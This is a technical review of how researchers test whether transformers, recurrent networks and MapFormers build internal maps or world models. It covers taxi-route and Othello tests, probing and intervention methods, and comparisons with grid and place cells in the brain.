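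Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on a five-square corridor with a third action, staying put. The networks' top predictions were always legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for treating different states differently. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not improved either score.

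The networks seemed to group states by their legal next moves. Squares 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor all allow the same moves, and the transformer separated squares like these less well (0.63) than squares with different legal moves (0.71). The gap was wider in Othello (0.46 versus 0.63). Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks carried over the legal moves more than the state itself.

Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that a model with separate codes for every state might still get a low score on the fine-tuning test. In the random-walk taxi model, 91% of intersection codes were closest to the average code for intersections with the same legal turns, yet the model still distinguished almost every individual intersection. Fine-tuning on 100 examples could easily spread a label across such similar codes. Running the fine-tuning test on the taxi model would settle the question for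 that case, but Beckmann and colleagues did not do so.

It is also unclear how well the scores predict useful learning. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three practical tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board, and report that networks with better scores did better. But the simplest recurrent network was the best of the five at separating different boards and the worst at all three tasks. The transformer judged who had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without earlier training, so it had learned something useful about the board despite its low scores.

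#### Testing for the wrong model of the world

In the best-known use of the fine-tuning test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions did not fit Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

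Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it did so only partly. When they trained new transformers on continuous coordinates with some noise added, the result depended on how many past positions the network was given. With 100, a linear probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the forces almost perfectly (R² = 0.999) but the ellipse less well.

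A network can therefore fail a test for one description of the world because it has learned another that predicts just as well. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by forces. But Liu and colleagues probed new networks, so they did not show that the original transformer had learned ellipses or that the new networks would pass the fine-tuning test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must choose which world model to test for, and that Vafa's method does not find the one a network uses.

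### What a failed test shows

A model that fails the compression test responds to the route as well as the place. That is a fault for anyone who wants to use its directions, whatever the cause. But the random-walk and shortest-path models both failed, and only the random-walk model had a usable map. The distinction test separated them better. The random-walk model scored almost perfectly on it, which would be hard to do without a detailed representation of the streets.

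Sometimes a model should treat two routes to the same place differently. The taxi sequences were at most about 100 tokens long, so a taxi that has already made 80 moves has fewer left than one that has made 10, even at the same intersection. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing routes of equal length.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failure by starting with short continuations and nearby destinations, then increasing the length and distance. A model that never learned to treat routes to the same place as equivalent should fail even the short tests, while one that loses track of its position later should fail only the longer ones. Researchers could also compare the probabilities the model gives to all the legal moves after each route, which would distinguish small differences from large ones better than a pass-or-fail score.

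A high compression score can be equally misleading. Beckmann and colleagues trained another random-walk model and tested it at intervals. After 200 training steps, only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets, yet it scored 0.404 for compression, not far below the finished model's 0.484. At that stage, its wrong predictions often agreed after two different routes to the same place.

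## Testing whether actions and observations are represented separately

The taxi models could memorise Manhattan because its streets never change. On the navigation grids, each sequence has a new arrangement of objects, so a model can reuse only its knowledge of how each move changes the position. To reuse it, the model has to update its represented position in response to moves but not objects.

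Suppose reading "bell" shifted the represented position one column to the right. On the worked route, the agent finds the frog at step 4, passes a bell at step 7 and returns to the frog's square at step 8. The model would look for the frog one column too far to the right. If that bell were a cup, the same moves would lead it to the correct square. Training could not fix this by adjusting how the model represents moves, because the size of the error depends on which objects the agent passes.

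Strictly, observations only need to all have the same effect. One observation follows every move, so a shift shared by all observations acts like part of the move. The reflections in PathAtt could work this way, but the simplest shared shift is zero, which is what MapFormers learn.

Moves should add nothing to the memory of what is at a place. When the agent moves left at step 8, a MapFormer that compares positions alone gives equal weight to three tokens at the square it reaches: the "up" that first brought it there, the "frog" and the latest "left". The model then averages their value vectors. If the value vectors for moves are close to zero, the average is about a third of the frog's vector and points in nearly the same direction. The result also depends on how the agent arrived if those vectors are long.

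### Measuring movement and content

These requirements lead to two measurements for each token. The update size is the magnitude of Δ, the vector that the token adds to the running sum, with one number for each block. The content size is the magnitude of the token's value vector, which the token contributes when attention selects it.

In a one-layer MapFormer, a token's update size and content size depend only on which token it is. The grid task has 21 tokens (four moves, 16 objects and the "empty" token), so 21 update sizes and 21 content sizes are enough for every world the network could be given. In a deeper network, the same token can have different effects in different contexts, so researchers would have to measure its effects over many walks.

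Rambaud and colleagues tracked the update sizes while a MapFormer learned the square grid. The network reached perfect accuracy as soon as moves produced large updates and observations produced updates close to zero. By the end of training, the value vectors of the moves were about a tenth as long as those of the observations. In an untrained network, the movement and value vectors were random for both kinds of token, so the split came from training.

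An average can hide a fault in a single token. If "bell" moved the position as far as a real step and the other 16 observations did not move it at all, the average update for observations would be only 6% of a step. Researchers should therefore list the tokens separately. They should also allow for the speed of each block, because the same Δ turns a fast block further than a slow one. An earlier version of the MapFormer paper plotted the rotation angle, which includes the speed, and the latest version plots Δ, but both show the split between actions and observations.

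The split coincides with perfect accuracy, but this does not establish that one caused the other. Researchers could test causation more directly by giving "bell" the update for "right" in a trained network, then checking whether the network fails to predict the frog at step 8 but still predicts correctly on returns that pass no bell.

### "Actions are matrices, observations are vectors"

Rambaud and colleagues describe the result in terms of vectors and matrices. A vector is a list of numbers that can represent a thing, such as a frog. A matrix turns one vector into another, as the rotation for "right" turns the code for one square into the code for the next. Their wording echoes a 2010 paper by Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli, who represented nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices that transform them.

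Every token in a MapFormer supplies both a matrix and a vector. Training on the grid brings each observation's matrix close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and each move's vector close to zero. The network therefore learns to separate actions from observations through the navigation task, without Rambaud and colleagues having built that separation into it.

In the bracket task, the same architecture does not learn to represent actions and observations separately. Each bracket moves the code, and its value vector also records its type and whether it opens or closes. This suits the task, because each bracket changes the depth and the network must also retrieve its type later. A researcher who expected every token to be either an action or an observation would wrongly count this as a failure.

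The design also makes the split easier to learn. Each token passes through a narrow channel, two numbers wide on the square grid, that can affect only the position, while its content passes through another channel. The model must learn what belongs in each channel, but the channels are built in. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has even more of the split built in, because it receives actions and observations as separate inputs. Small update sizes for observations are therefore evidence that a MapFormer has sorted its tokens correctly, but not that an ordinary transformer would do the same.

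Some networks, such as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, use observations to correct errors in their represented position. The same bell could then shift the position left on one occasion, right on another, and not at all when the position was already correct. A one-layer MapFormer cannot make such corrections because each token's update is fixed. In networks that can, researchers should measure the effect of observations when the represented position is accurate, or they may mistake a useful correction for a fault.

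### Place cells and grid cells

Brains may separate structure from content in a similar way. A place cell in the hippocampus typically fires when an animal is at one or two places in an enclosure. A grid cell in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places that form a regular lattice. When the animal enters a different enclosure, its place cells start firing at new, apparently random places. Neuroscientists call this remapping. Grid cells keep their lattices, and the lattices of cells with the same spacing keep their positions relative to one another, although they may all shift together.

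The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine developed similar units. Its position units became grid-like, and many of the units that combine position with observation became like place cells. A combined unit is active only where both of its inputs are active. New objects can therefore shift its activity to a different place, but only to one where its position input is also active.

Whittington and colleagues predicted that real place cells follow the same rule. For example, a place cell that fires at 50 cm along a wall might depend on a grid cell that fires at 10, 50 and 90 cm. If the grid cell fires at the same positions in a new enclosure, the place cell might move to 10 or 90 cm but should not move to 30 cm. The move would look arbitrary to someone who recorded only the place cell.

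They tested the prediction on recordings that other experiments had made of both cell types in the same animals:

1. Find the place where a place cell fires most in each of two enclosures.
2. Look up how strongly a grid cell from the same animal fires at each of those places.
3. Do this for every pair of a place cell and a grid cell, and correlate the values from one enclosure with those from the other.
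4. Repeat the calculation many times with the place cells' peaks moved at random, to find out how large a correlation chance would produce.

| | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in the experiment | 7 | 4 |
| Enclosures | two 1 m boxes with different textures, sights and smells | a real and a virtual 60 cm box |
| Strict selection of cells | 115 pairs, r = 0.32 (p < 0.01) | 64 pairs, r = 0.27 (p < 0.05) |
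| Looser selection | 255 pairs, r = 0.63 (p < 0.05) | 148 pairs, r = 0.54 (p < 0.05) |

The result would be trivial if the animals had not noticed the change of enclosure. Whittington and colleagues compared each cell's firing pattern in the two enclosures and found correlations near zero for both cell types. When the rats returned to an enclosure they had already visited, the patterns were similar again. The researchers also left out place cells that fired near the walls, because cells that respond to walls could have created a link between the enclosures. Whittington, Muller and colleagues had already reported the rat result in *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (2018), where they confirmed that the measure also correlated across two visits to the same box.

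The looser selections have larger correlations, but they are not stronger evidence. For the strict selections, the researchers replaced each grid cell's recorded activity with an idealised lattice, so that grid cells could differ only in lattice position, spacing and angle. The looser selections used the recorded activity, so a grid cell that fires at a high rate everywhere gives high values in both enclosures, whichever places the researchers compare. Randomly moving the place cells' peaks does not remove this effect, which probably explains why a correlation of 0.63 in the rats was less significant than one of 0.32.

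A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation, but Whittington and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 when they ran the same analysis on the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, whose place-like units depend on its grid-like ones by design. Grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and nobody knew which group influenced which place cell, so many of the pairs were probably unrelated. The evidence from animals is still modest. Many pairs share a cell and so are not independent, and the strict criteria excluded some animals. A second measure, the distance from a place cell's peak to the nearest peak of a grid cell, was significant in the rats but only showed a trend in the mice.

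Whittington and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from mice that ran laps of a track and received a reward on every fourth lap. Some hippocampal cells fired mainly on one of the four laps. When the surroundings changed, these cells fired at new places on the track but usually on the same lap. The model's units did the same. The animal sees the same things on each lap, so a unit in the model can get the lap number only from its position input.

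Researchers can also look for shared structure without recording single cells. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, people learned two graphs with different objects. The researchers measured brain responses when an object from one graph followed an object from the other. The response in medial prefrontal cortex depended on the distance between the two objects' positions, as if both graphs lay on one map. The same comparison would work in a sequence model. After the model has explored two worlds with different objects, its internal activity should be more alike for nearby positions than for distant ones.

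### When one code holds both position and content

Most networks have no units reserved for position, and a single unit may respond to both the agent's square and the object on it. A model with this mixed code can still have a map. MapWM uses the same units for squares and objects, yet learned the square grid almost perfectly.

The important question is whether the model represents position in the same way for every object. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced a suitable test, cross-condition generalisation, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear probe under some conditions and test it under others. The table shows how two codes might represent a western and an eastern square, each holding either a cup or a frog.

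| Square and object | Mixed code (two units) | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| West, cup | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| East, cup | 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| West, frog | −1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| East, frog | 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

A probe trained only on cups can separate west from east in the mixed code by doubling the first number and adding the second. The result is 0 for west and 5 for east with both cups and frogs, so the probe also works on frogs, even though both units respond to both the square and the object. In the other code, the probe learns to use the first two units. Both are silent when the agent finds a frog, so the probe performs at chance. A probe trained on all four combinations would succeed with either code, so its success would not distinguish them.

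Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score measures the same property more directly. In the mixed code, going from west to east changes the activity by (2, 1) for both objects, so the cosine between the two changes is 1. It is 0 in the code with one unit per combination.

To test their measures, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Ordinary probes could decode all 35 groupings from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. However, probes generalised to digits left out of their training only for the two groupings the network had learned to report. Ordinary decoding therefore could not show which distinctions structured the network's activity.

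The same difference appeared in monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules currently applied. Shortly after an image appeared, a probe could read the current set from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but it was at chance on conditions it had not trained on. In the hippocampus, the probe did generalise. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased prey in a video game. The neurons responded to combinations of the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, as well as to where the player was looking, and their code still allowed generalisation.

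Whether generalisation tracks behaviour better than ordinary decoding is less certain. When the monkeys in Bernardi and colleagues' study made errors, the probe's generalisation accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by 7 in each of two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 7 points in the hippocampus and by 6 and 5 in the prefrontal areas. Only the falls in generalisation were statistically significant, but the two measures fell by similar amounts in the prefrontal areas, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were much less precise.

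### Applying the test to an ordinary network

For a transformer trained on the grid, the test could work as follows:

1. Run the transformer through many new worlds. Record its internal activity just after it reads each object, together with the agent's true position relative to the start. (Before the object arrives, the activity cannot yet mix it with the position.)
2. Train a probe to tell whether the agent is west or east of its starting column, using only squares that hold one of eight objects.
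3. Test the probe on squares that hold the other eight, and compare the result with its accuracy on new examples of the first eight.
4. Repeat with different divisions of the objects. Then do the reverse, training a probe to identify objects at some positions and testing it at others.

If the model represents position and content separately, the probe's accuracy should hardly fall on unfamiliar objects. A high score can still be misleading, because the probe might be detecting the agent's latest move instead of its position. An agent east of its starting column is more likely to have just moved right, and the latest move doesn't depend on the object either. Researchers can prevent this by selecting examples so that each move is equally common on both sides of the starting column.

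A low score may mean that the researchers measured at the wrong moment. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, a probe could decode the current rule from one monkey's brain activity soon after a cue appeared, but it did not generalise across conditions until later. Similarly, a transformer might separate position from content in only some of its layers.

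Researchers who find no separate representation may have probed the wrong part of the network. In a one-layer MapFormer, position affects only how strongly tokens attend to one another, so a probe on the layer's output would find little trace of position. Each memory unit in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine multiplies a position unit by an observation unit. A probe for position trained on the memory units with some objects might therefore fail with others, while a probe on the position units succeeded.

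George and colleagues' clone-structured graph would fail the test everywhere, because each of its hidden states belongs to a single observation. But it could still reuse its map in a room with new observations, because it stores the connections between states in one set of weights and the observation for each state in another. Since the separation is in the weights rather than the activity, moving the model to a new room is a better test for it than a probe.

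## Finding a position inside the network and testing whether it is used

Researchers can often read the agent's position from a network's activity, but the network may not use what they find. In the taxi model trained on shortest paths, a probe could read the current intersection, yet editing the code along the probe's directions seldom produced the predicted turn. A full test therefore reads the position and then alters it:

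1. Run the trained network through many new worlds. Record its internal activity h at each step, together with the agent's true position p relative to the start.
2. Fit a linear probe, p̂ = Wh + b, on some worlds and score it on others. A common score is R² = 1 − Σ|p − p̂|² / Σ|p − p̄|², where p̄ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.
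3. Repeat this with an untrained copy of the network, and again with the position labels shuffled.
4. Change the activity so that it encodes a different position, and check whether the prediction changes to match.

### Why an untrained network can contain the position

A linear probe can find an agent's position even in an untrained network that cannot predict anything. On an open grid, the agent's column is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. In an untrained transformer, the attention weights are nearly equal, so the first layer roughly averages the value vectors of all the tokens so far. If eight of the agent's 20 moves were "right" and five were "left", the average contains both tokens in those proportions, and the probe can recover the difference of three columns. An untrained recurrent network can give a similar result on short walks, because its state holds a fading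 trace of recent moves.

On an open grid, a probe applied directly to the whole list of moves would also recover the agent's position, since it only has to add them up. Position on an open grid therefore fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement that the same kind of probe must not work on the raw input. A better test uses a world where adding up the moves gives the wrong answer, such as one where the agent sometimes walks into a wall and stays where it is. If a probe of the network still recovers the right square, the network contains information about position that a sum of the moves doesn't provide.

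A probe with hundreds of inputs and only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels. Training it on shuffled labels shows how well it does when the labels are unrelated to the network's activity.

Researchers can also shuffle the coordinates of whole squares, so that every visit to the same square gets the same wrong coordinates. Suppose a network gave each of 16 squares its own unrelated code. A linear probe could still convert those codes into the right columns and rows, because a linear map can send 16 independent points in a space of several hundred dimensions to any 16 targets. The probe would do equally well with the shuffled coordinates. Its success is evidence that the code has the geometry of a grid only if it does better with the real coordinates.

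### Changing the position

Researchers can change the encoded position from square A to square B by replacing the network's current activity h with h + μ(B) − μ(A), where μ(A) and μ(B) are its average activity at the two squares. Beckmann and colleagues did this in the taxi model.

At step 8 of the worked route, the agent reaches column 1, row 1, and the right prediction is "frog". Moving the encoded position up one row should change the prediction to "empty", but this would be a poor test. Half the squares in training are empty, so a network damaged by the edit might also predict "empty". Moving the position down one row should give "cup", but a transition cache predicts "cup" without any edit. Moving it right should give "bell", which neither damage nor a transition cache predicts. Edits of the same size in random directions show how often the prediction changes to "bell" by accident.

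If the edit has no effect, the network may still use the position but store it in several places, only one of which the researchers changed. If the edit has an effect, the network uses the stored position, but the result doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

### Othello and mazes

The best-known early example uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. A probe with one hidden layer read the state of the squares from the network's activity with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a probe of an untrained network. When the researchers edited the network's activity to encode a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach.

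Linear probes had done much worse, so the more flexible probe might itself have computed part of the board position. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection in 2023. They found that a linear probe works well when trained to classify disks by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify disks as black or white.

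*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argued that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each of which covers a small part of it. The interventions cannot address this criticism, because a network can depend on its encoded board and still compute it in a way that fails in unusual games.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Alex Spies and colleagues applied the method to mazes. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the transformer's activity into separate features, and found some that represented connections between squares. Switching such a feature on changed the transformer's behaviour more easily than switching one off, possibly because the transformer stored the connections redundantly. However, the transformer received a list of the maze's connections as input, so the experiment shows that it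 used a map it had been given rather than one it had to build from moving around.

### A recurrent network that receives only displacements

Ventura and colleagues studied a network that had to build its own map. In their letter-jumping task, each scene contained four to six letters, and the same letter could appear more than once. The network had to predict the next letter from the current one and the displacement between them, and never received a position. It had three layers of 512 units and trained on about 8 million sequences of 100 steps. After training, its weights were fixed, and its accuracy in new scenes rose as it saw more of the letters, peaking within 35 steps.

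The behavioural evidence is strong. Across 500 scenes, the network was 99.2% accurate on jumps whose displacements Ventura and colleagues had left out of the first 100 steps of a test sequence. These displacements were not withheld from training, so the network may have been familiar with their kind. But it had never made those particular jumps in those scenes, so a transition cache would have failed.

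#### Decoding the position

To look for the position itself, the researchers placed six letters at the corners and centre of a regular pentagon and trained classifiers on the network's activity between steps 35 and 100. In the first layer, the classifiers identified both the current and next positions perfectly, and accuracy fell slightly in later layers. The classifiers identified the position two steps ahead only 20% of the time, which is chance level because the next jump always leads to one of the other five letters.

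Ventura and colleagues interpret this as path integration, but the pentagon layout allows a simpler explanation. The 30 possible jumps between the six positions all differ in length or direction, so the latest displacement alone is enough to identify where a jump starts and ends. A large untrained network might separate the 30 displacements enough for a classifier to tell them apart, and Ventura and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a network.

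Placing the letters in two rows of three would remove the problem, because the agent could make the same jump from several positions. The 99.2% result does not depend on the pentagon and is the better evidence that the network combines displacements.

#### Testing for binding

A network could encode a letter and a position without recording that they belong together. Ventura and colleagues tested for this by training a classifier to identify the pair directly, out of 156 possibilities (26 letters × 6 positions). They compared its accuracy with the product of the accuracies for decoding letter and position separately. If the letter is decodable 90% of the time and the position 80%, and the errors are independent, both should be decoded correctly 72% of the time. Higher accuracy on the pair suggests that the network has a code for the combination. The comparison can't reveal such a code when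 both parts are perfectly decodable, because the product is already 100%.

The classifier's score for the next letter and next position as a pair exceeded the product in the first two layers. Its score for the current letter and position exceeded the product in one layer. As a control, the researchers tried mismatched pairs, such as the current letter with the next position. These showed little or no gain, and some scored below the product, so the classifier was not just better at pairs in general. An LSTM, a second type of recurrent network, gave similar results.

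However, errors that occur together can produce the same gain. If letter and position are each decodable 90% of the time and always fail at the same steps, the pair is also decodable 90% of the time, above the 81% expected if the errors were independent. A network that occasionally computes the wrong next position should also get the next letter wrong at those steps. The current letter is part of the input, so it would not fail along with the next position. The mismatch control therefore can't fully separate binding from shared errors.

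#### Changing the scene

In one test of the network's memory, Ventura and colleagues replaced a letter at step 35, after the network had learned the scene. Its predictions for the other positions did not get worse, but it learned the new letter only gradually. During the next 30 steps, its most common error at the changed position was to predict the old letter. After 180 steps, it made this error much less often.

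When a new letter appeared at an unused position instead, the network reached its best accuracy after about 50 steps, or about eight visits to the new letter, since the scene had six letters. It learned as well when the letter appeared at step 100 as at step 35. The dictionary in the ten-line program described earlier would need only one visit in either case, and would replace an old letter immediately. The network's memory therefore behaves more like a set of overlapping, competing traces than like a dictionary.

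Another experiment tested whether the network could bind any letter to any position. During training, the letter k appeared only at one point, and no other letter appeared within 0.25 units of that point. During testing, the researchers put k in the other three quarters of the plane and a different letter at the reserved point. The network learned both arrangements, so it had not just memorised which letters can go where.

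All these experiments changed the network's input without directly editing its internal activity. They show that its predictions follow the arrangement of the scene, but not that those predictions depend on the position the classifiers found. A direct test would be to add the difference between two position codes to the internal activity and check whether the network then predicts the letter at the second position.

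### When a transformer stops needing the moves

Baumgartner and colleagues did intervene on internal activity. They studied the GPT-2 copies that learned random walks and shortest paths, plus a third made by training the shortest-path copy further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. All three had 12 layers.

In the random-walk copy, a linear probe for the agent's column and row improved from R² = 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.93 in layer 8. The rise is informative because a probe that could fit anything should have done well in layer 1 too. The probe's directions for columns and rows were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, but this is weak evidence for Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusion that the network has separate coordinates. This version of GPT-2 has 768 units per layer, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Stronger evidence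 is that the two directions in which the activity varied most, which the researchers found without using the coordinates, lined up with the axes of the grid.

The position was easier to see in some parts of the network than in others. In the last two layers, the codes grouped squares by the moves available from them, so corners, edges and central squares formed separate clusters. This arrangement is suited to selecting a legal move, but a researcher who examined only those layers could have missed the map.

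#### Removing the direction tokens

The main intervention tested through how many layers the network needs the record of past moves. In one task, the agent goes north, west, south and east around a square, and the network has to name the square where it started. At the input to a chosen layer, the researchers set the activity of every direction token except the last to zero and left the square names unchanged. If the network still answers correctly, earlier layers have already copied the necessary information from the erased tokens.

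The random-walk copy gave two different results:

- On trips out and straight back, accuracy was 65% when the researchers erased the directions at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 look at the square before the current one, so the network was probably using a rule for reversals.
- On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the directions in the early layers, and jumped to 100% from layer 8 onwards.

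The jump occurs at the layer where the probe is most accurate. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that by that layer the network has combined the moves into a map and no longer needs the moves themselves.

In the two copies trained on shortest paths, accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers erased the directions in later layers. These copies depended on the direction tokens throughout the network, which Baumgartner and colleagues describe as continual path integration, in contrast to a stored map. The random-walk copy must also combine the moves, but it finishes by layer 8.

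This is good evidence that the copies process moves differently, but it doesn't show what the random-walk copy holds in layer 8. The last direction token remains in place and can collect information from all the earlier ones in layers 1 to 7, so by layer 8 it might contain a position or already contain the answer. The copies were also doing different tasks. Naming one square takes a single prediction, while a shortest path takes several, and each may require the network to use the earlier moves again. Giving every copy the same task would make the comparison fairer.

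The third copy shows that a model can depend on direction tokens and still generalise. It depended on them in the same way as its parent, but its extra training had raised its average accuracy to 42% on 5-by-5 grids, 17% on 6-by-6 grids, and 78% on the edge-to-edge paths where its parent had nearly always failed.

#### Transplanting a direction

In another experiment, the researchers ran the random-walk copy on two different walks and copied the layer 1 activity for the latest direction from one walk into the other. On the worked route, this would mean replacing "left" with an "up" from another world as the agent leaves the upper bell. The network should then predict "leaf", because the leaf is above the bell in the current world. In 97.4% of trials, the network predicted the square that the copied direction led to from the current position in the receiving walk. In 2.2%, it predicted the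 square from the other walk instead.

The network therefore has a code for each direction that works from different places, as a map requires. But layer 1 is so close to the input that the edit is almost the same as changing the word "left" to "up". Nobody changed the position found in layer 8, so the decoded coordinates are well supported, but they haven't been shown to control the predictions.

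### Units that resemble grid cells

Some researchers look for individual units that resemble the brain's grid cells, instead of reading a position from many units at once. Grid cells with the same spacing form a module, and their hexagonal lattices differ only by a shift. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration.

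A module of four cells can track position along a row of squares in a repeating pattern. The first cell fires at columns 0, 4, 8 and so on, the second at 1, 5, 9, the third at 2, 6, 10, and the fourth at 3, 7, 11. If the second cell is active and the agent moves right, the third must fire next, wherever the agent is. Another module of five cells repeats every five columns. Together, the nine cells give 20 columns different codes, whereas a code with one cell per column would need 20 cells. The blocks of a MapFormer that turn at different speeds work in a similar way.

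Evidence also comes from mice. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing a receptor from the region around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. The mice became worse at path integration.

#### The case for grid-like units

In 2018, two teams reported units with grid-like activity in artificial networks trained to track position. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found lattices that were often square, and Andrea Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger network that learned to navigate. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later obtained hexagonal lattices and developed a theory of when they should appear. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, describe that theory as a unifying one that identifies the constraints a network needs.

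Grid-like units would be good evidence that a network path-integrates if path integration reliably produced them. Other kinds of training seem to produce different units. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop grid-like activity, while those trained to reproduce their sensory input develop place-cell-like activity.

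#### The case against

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how reliably networks that learn to track position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few had any grid-like units.

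The result depended on the format in which the networks had to report their position:

| Output format | Most networks learned the position | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates or angle and distance | yes | no |
| Units that each respond around one place | yes | no |
| The same, with a ring of inhibition around each place | yes | only with carefully chosen settings |
| Rings of inhibition, but with varied sizes and several places per unit | yes | no |

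The variety in the last format is closer to that of real place cells. In a search of 1,086 runs with one version of the inhibitory ring, only one produced lattices as good as those from the best format. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did not.

A short calculation shows why the ring matters. In one dimension, an output unit with an excitatory centre of width σ(E) and strength α(E), and an inhibitory surround of width σ(I) and strength α(I), responds to a pattern that repeats with frequency k in proportion to

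f(k) = α(E)σ(E)·exp(−σ(E)²k²/2) − α(I)σ(I)·exp(−σ(I)²k²/2).

Without the surround, f is largest at k = 0, which means no repetition. With a centre of width 1 and strength 1, and a surround of width 2 and strength 0.4, f is 0.20 at k = 0 and peaks at 0.51 at k = 0.88, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 7.1 units. The target output therefore favours a repeating pattern with a particular spacing before the network has learned anything about movement. As this predicts, the spacing of the lattices in the trained networks grew with the width of the target units. The networks also nearly always learned a single spacing, whereas an animal has several modules, each with its own spacing.

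Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for special settings a decisive objection, because the brain might use those settings. The more serious problem, in their view, is that real place cells do not appear to have the inhibitory ring. They argue that several modules of grid cells emerge when a network must, all at once, path-integrate, keep its activity low and never negative, and give each position a code that a nonlinear decoder can distinguish from the others. Two models that combine these demands have produced several modules.

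Pressure to keep neural activity low and positive might explain why brains have grid cells. An ordinary transformer has no such pressure, so it could have an accurate map without any grid-like units. Researchers therefore can't conclude from the absence of such units that a transformer lacks a map.

#### Similar units without a map

Grid-like units can also appear in networks that don't track position. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports them in networks that do non-spatial tasks and have no memory of earlier inputs. Dorrell and Whittington mention concerns that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. A lattice score therefore needs its own control, such as the scores of smoothed noise and of an untrained copy of the network.

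*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* makes a similar point about other spatial cells. The researchers gave image-recognition networks views of a virtual room from 289 places and 24 directions. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, cells that respond to the direction an animal faces, or cells that respond near walls. Untrained networks contained such units too. The researchers could decode the viewer's location from both trained and untrained networks, and removing the most place-like units hardly reduced the accuracy.

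Reviewers of the paper objected that it did not test for grid cells and that decoding position from many units is a weak test. They also noted that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, when there is no view to respond to. The authors replied that they were proposing a baseline that claims about special cells should have to beat, not a model of the brain.

For sequence models, the most important difference is how much the input reveals about position. A view of a room shows where the viewer is standing, so even random processing of the image preserves the location, whereas a single observation on the navigation grids reveals almost nothing. Researchers who test a model on images therefore need to control more carefully for position information in the input than those who use symbols.

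Similarity to brain recordings is no more reliable as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss networks that predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, although such networks had few grid-like units and only one grid spacing. Networks whose activity varied in more dimensions predicted it better. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the match may come from having more patterns to fit to the data, though they call their evidence preliminary.

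#### Removing the grid-like units

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested whether a network uses its hexagonal, grid-like units to path-integrate. They trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units on path integration in three environments, using Sorscher and colleagues' design. Hexagonal units appeared, but removing them impaired path integration no more than removing units at random.

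Path integration depended on a different group of 604 units. Most were active in parallel bands across the environment, and together their activity traced the surface of a doughnut, or torus, which is the natural shape for a position that repeats in two directions. When the researchers removed 200 of these units, about 5% of the network, the torus broke up and the network almost completely lost its ability to path-integrate. Fifty-six of the 604 units were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the 89 expected by chance.

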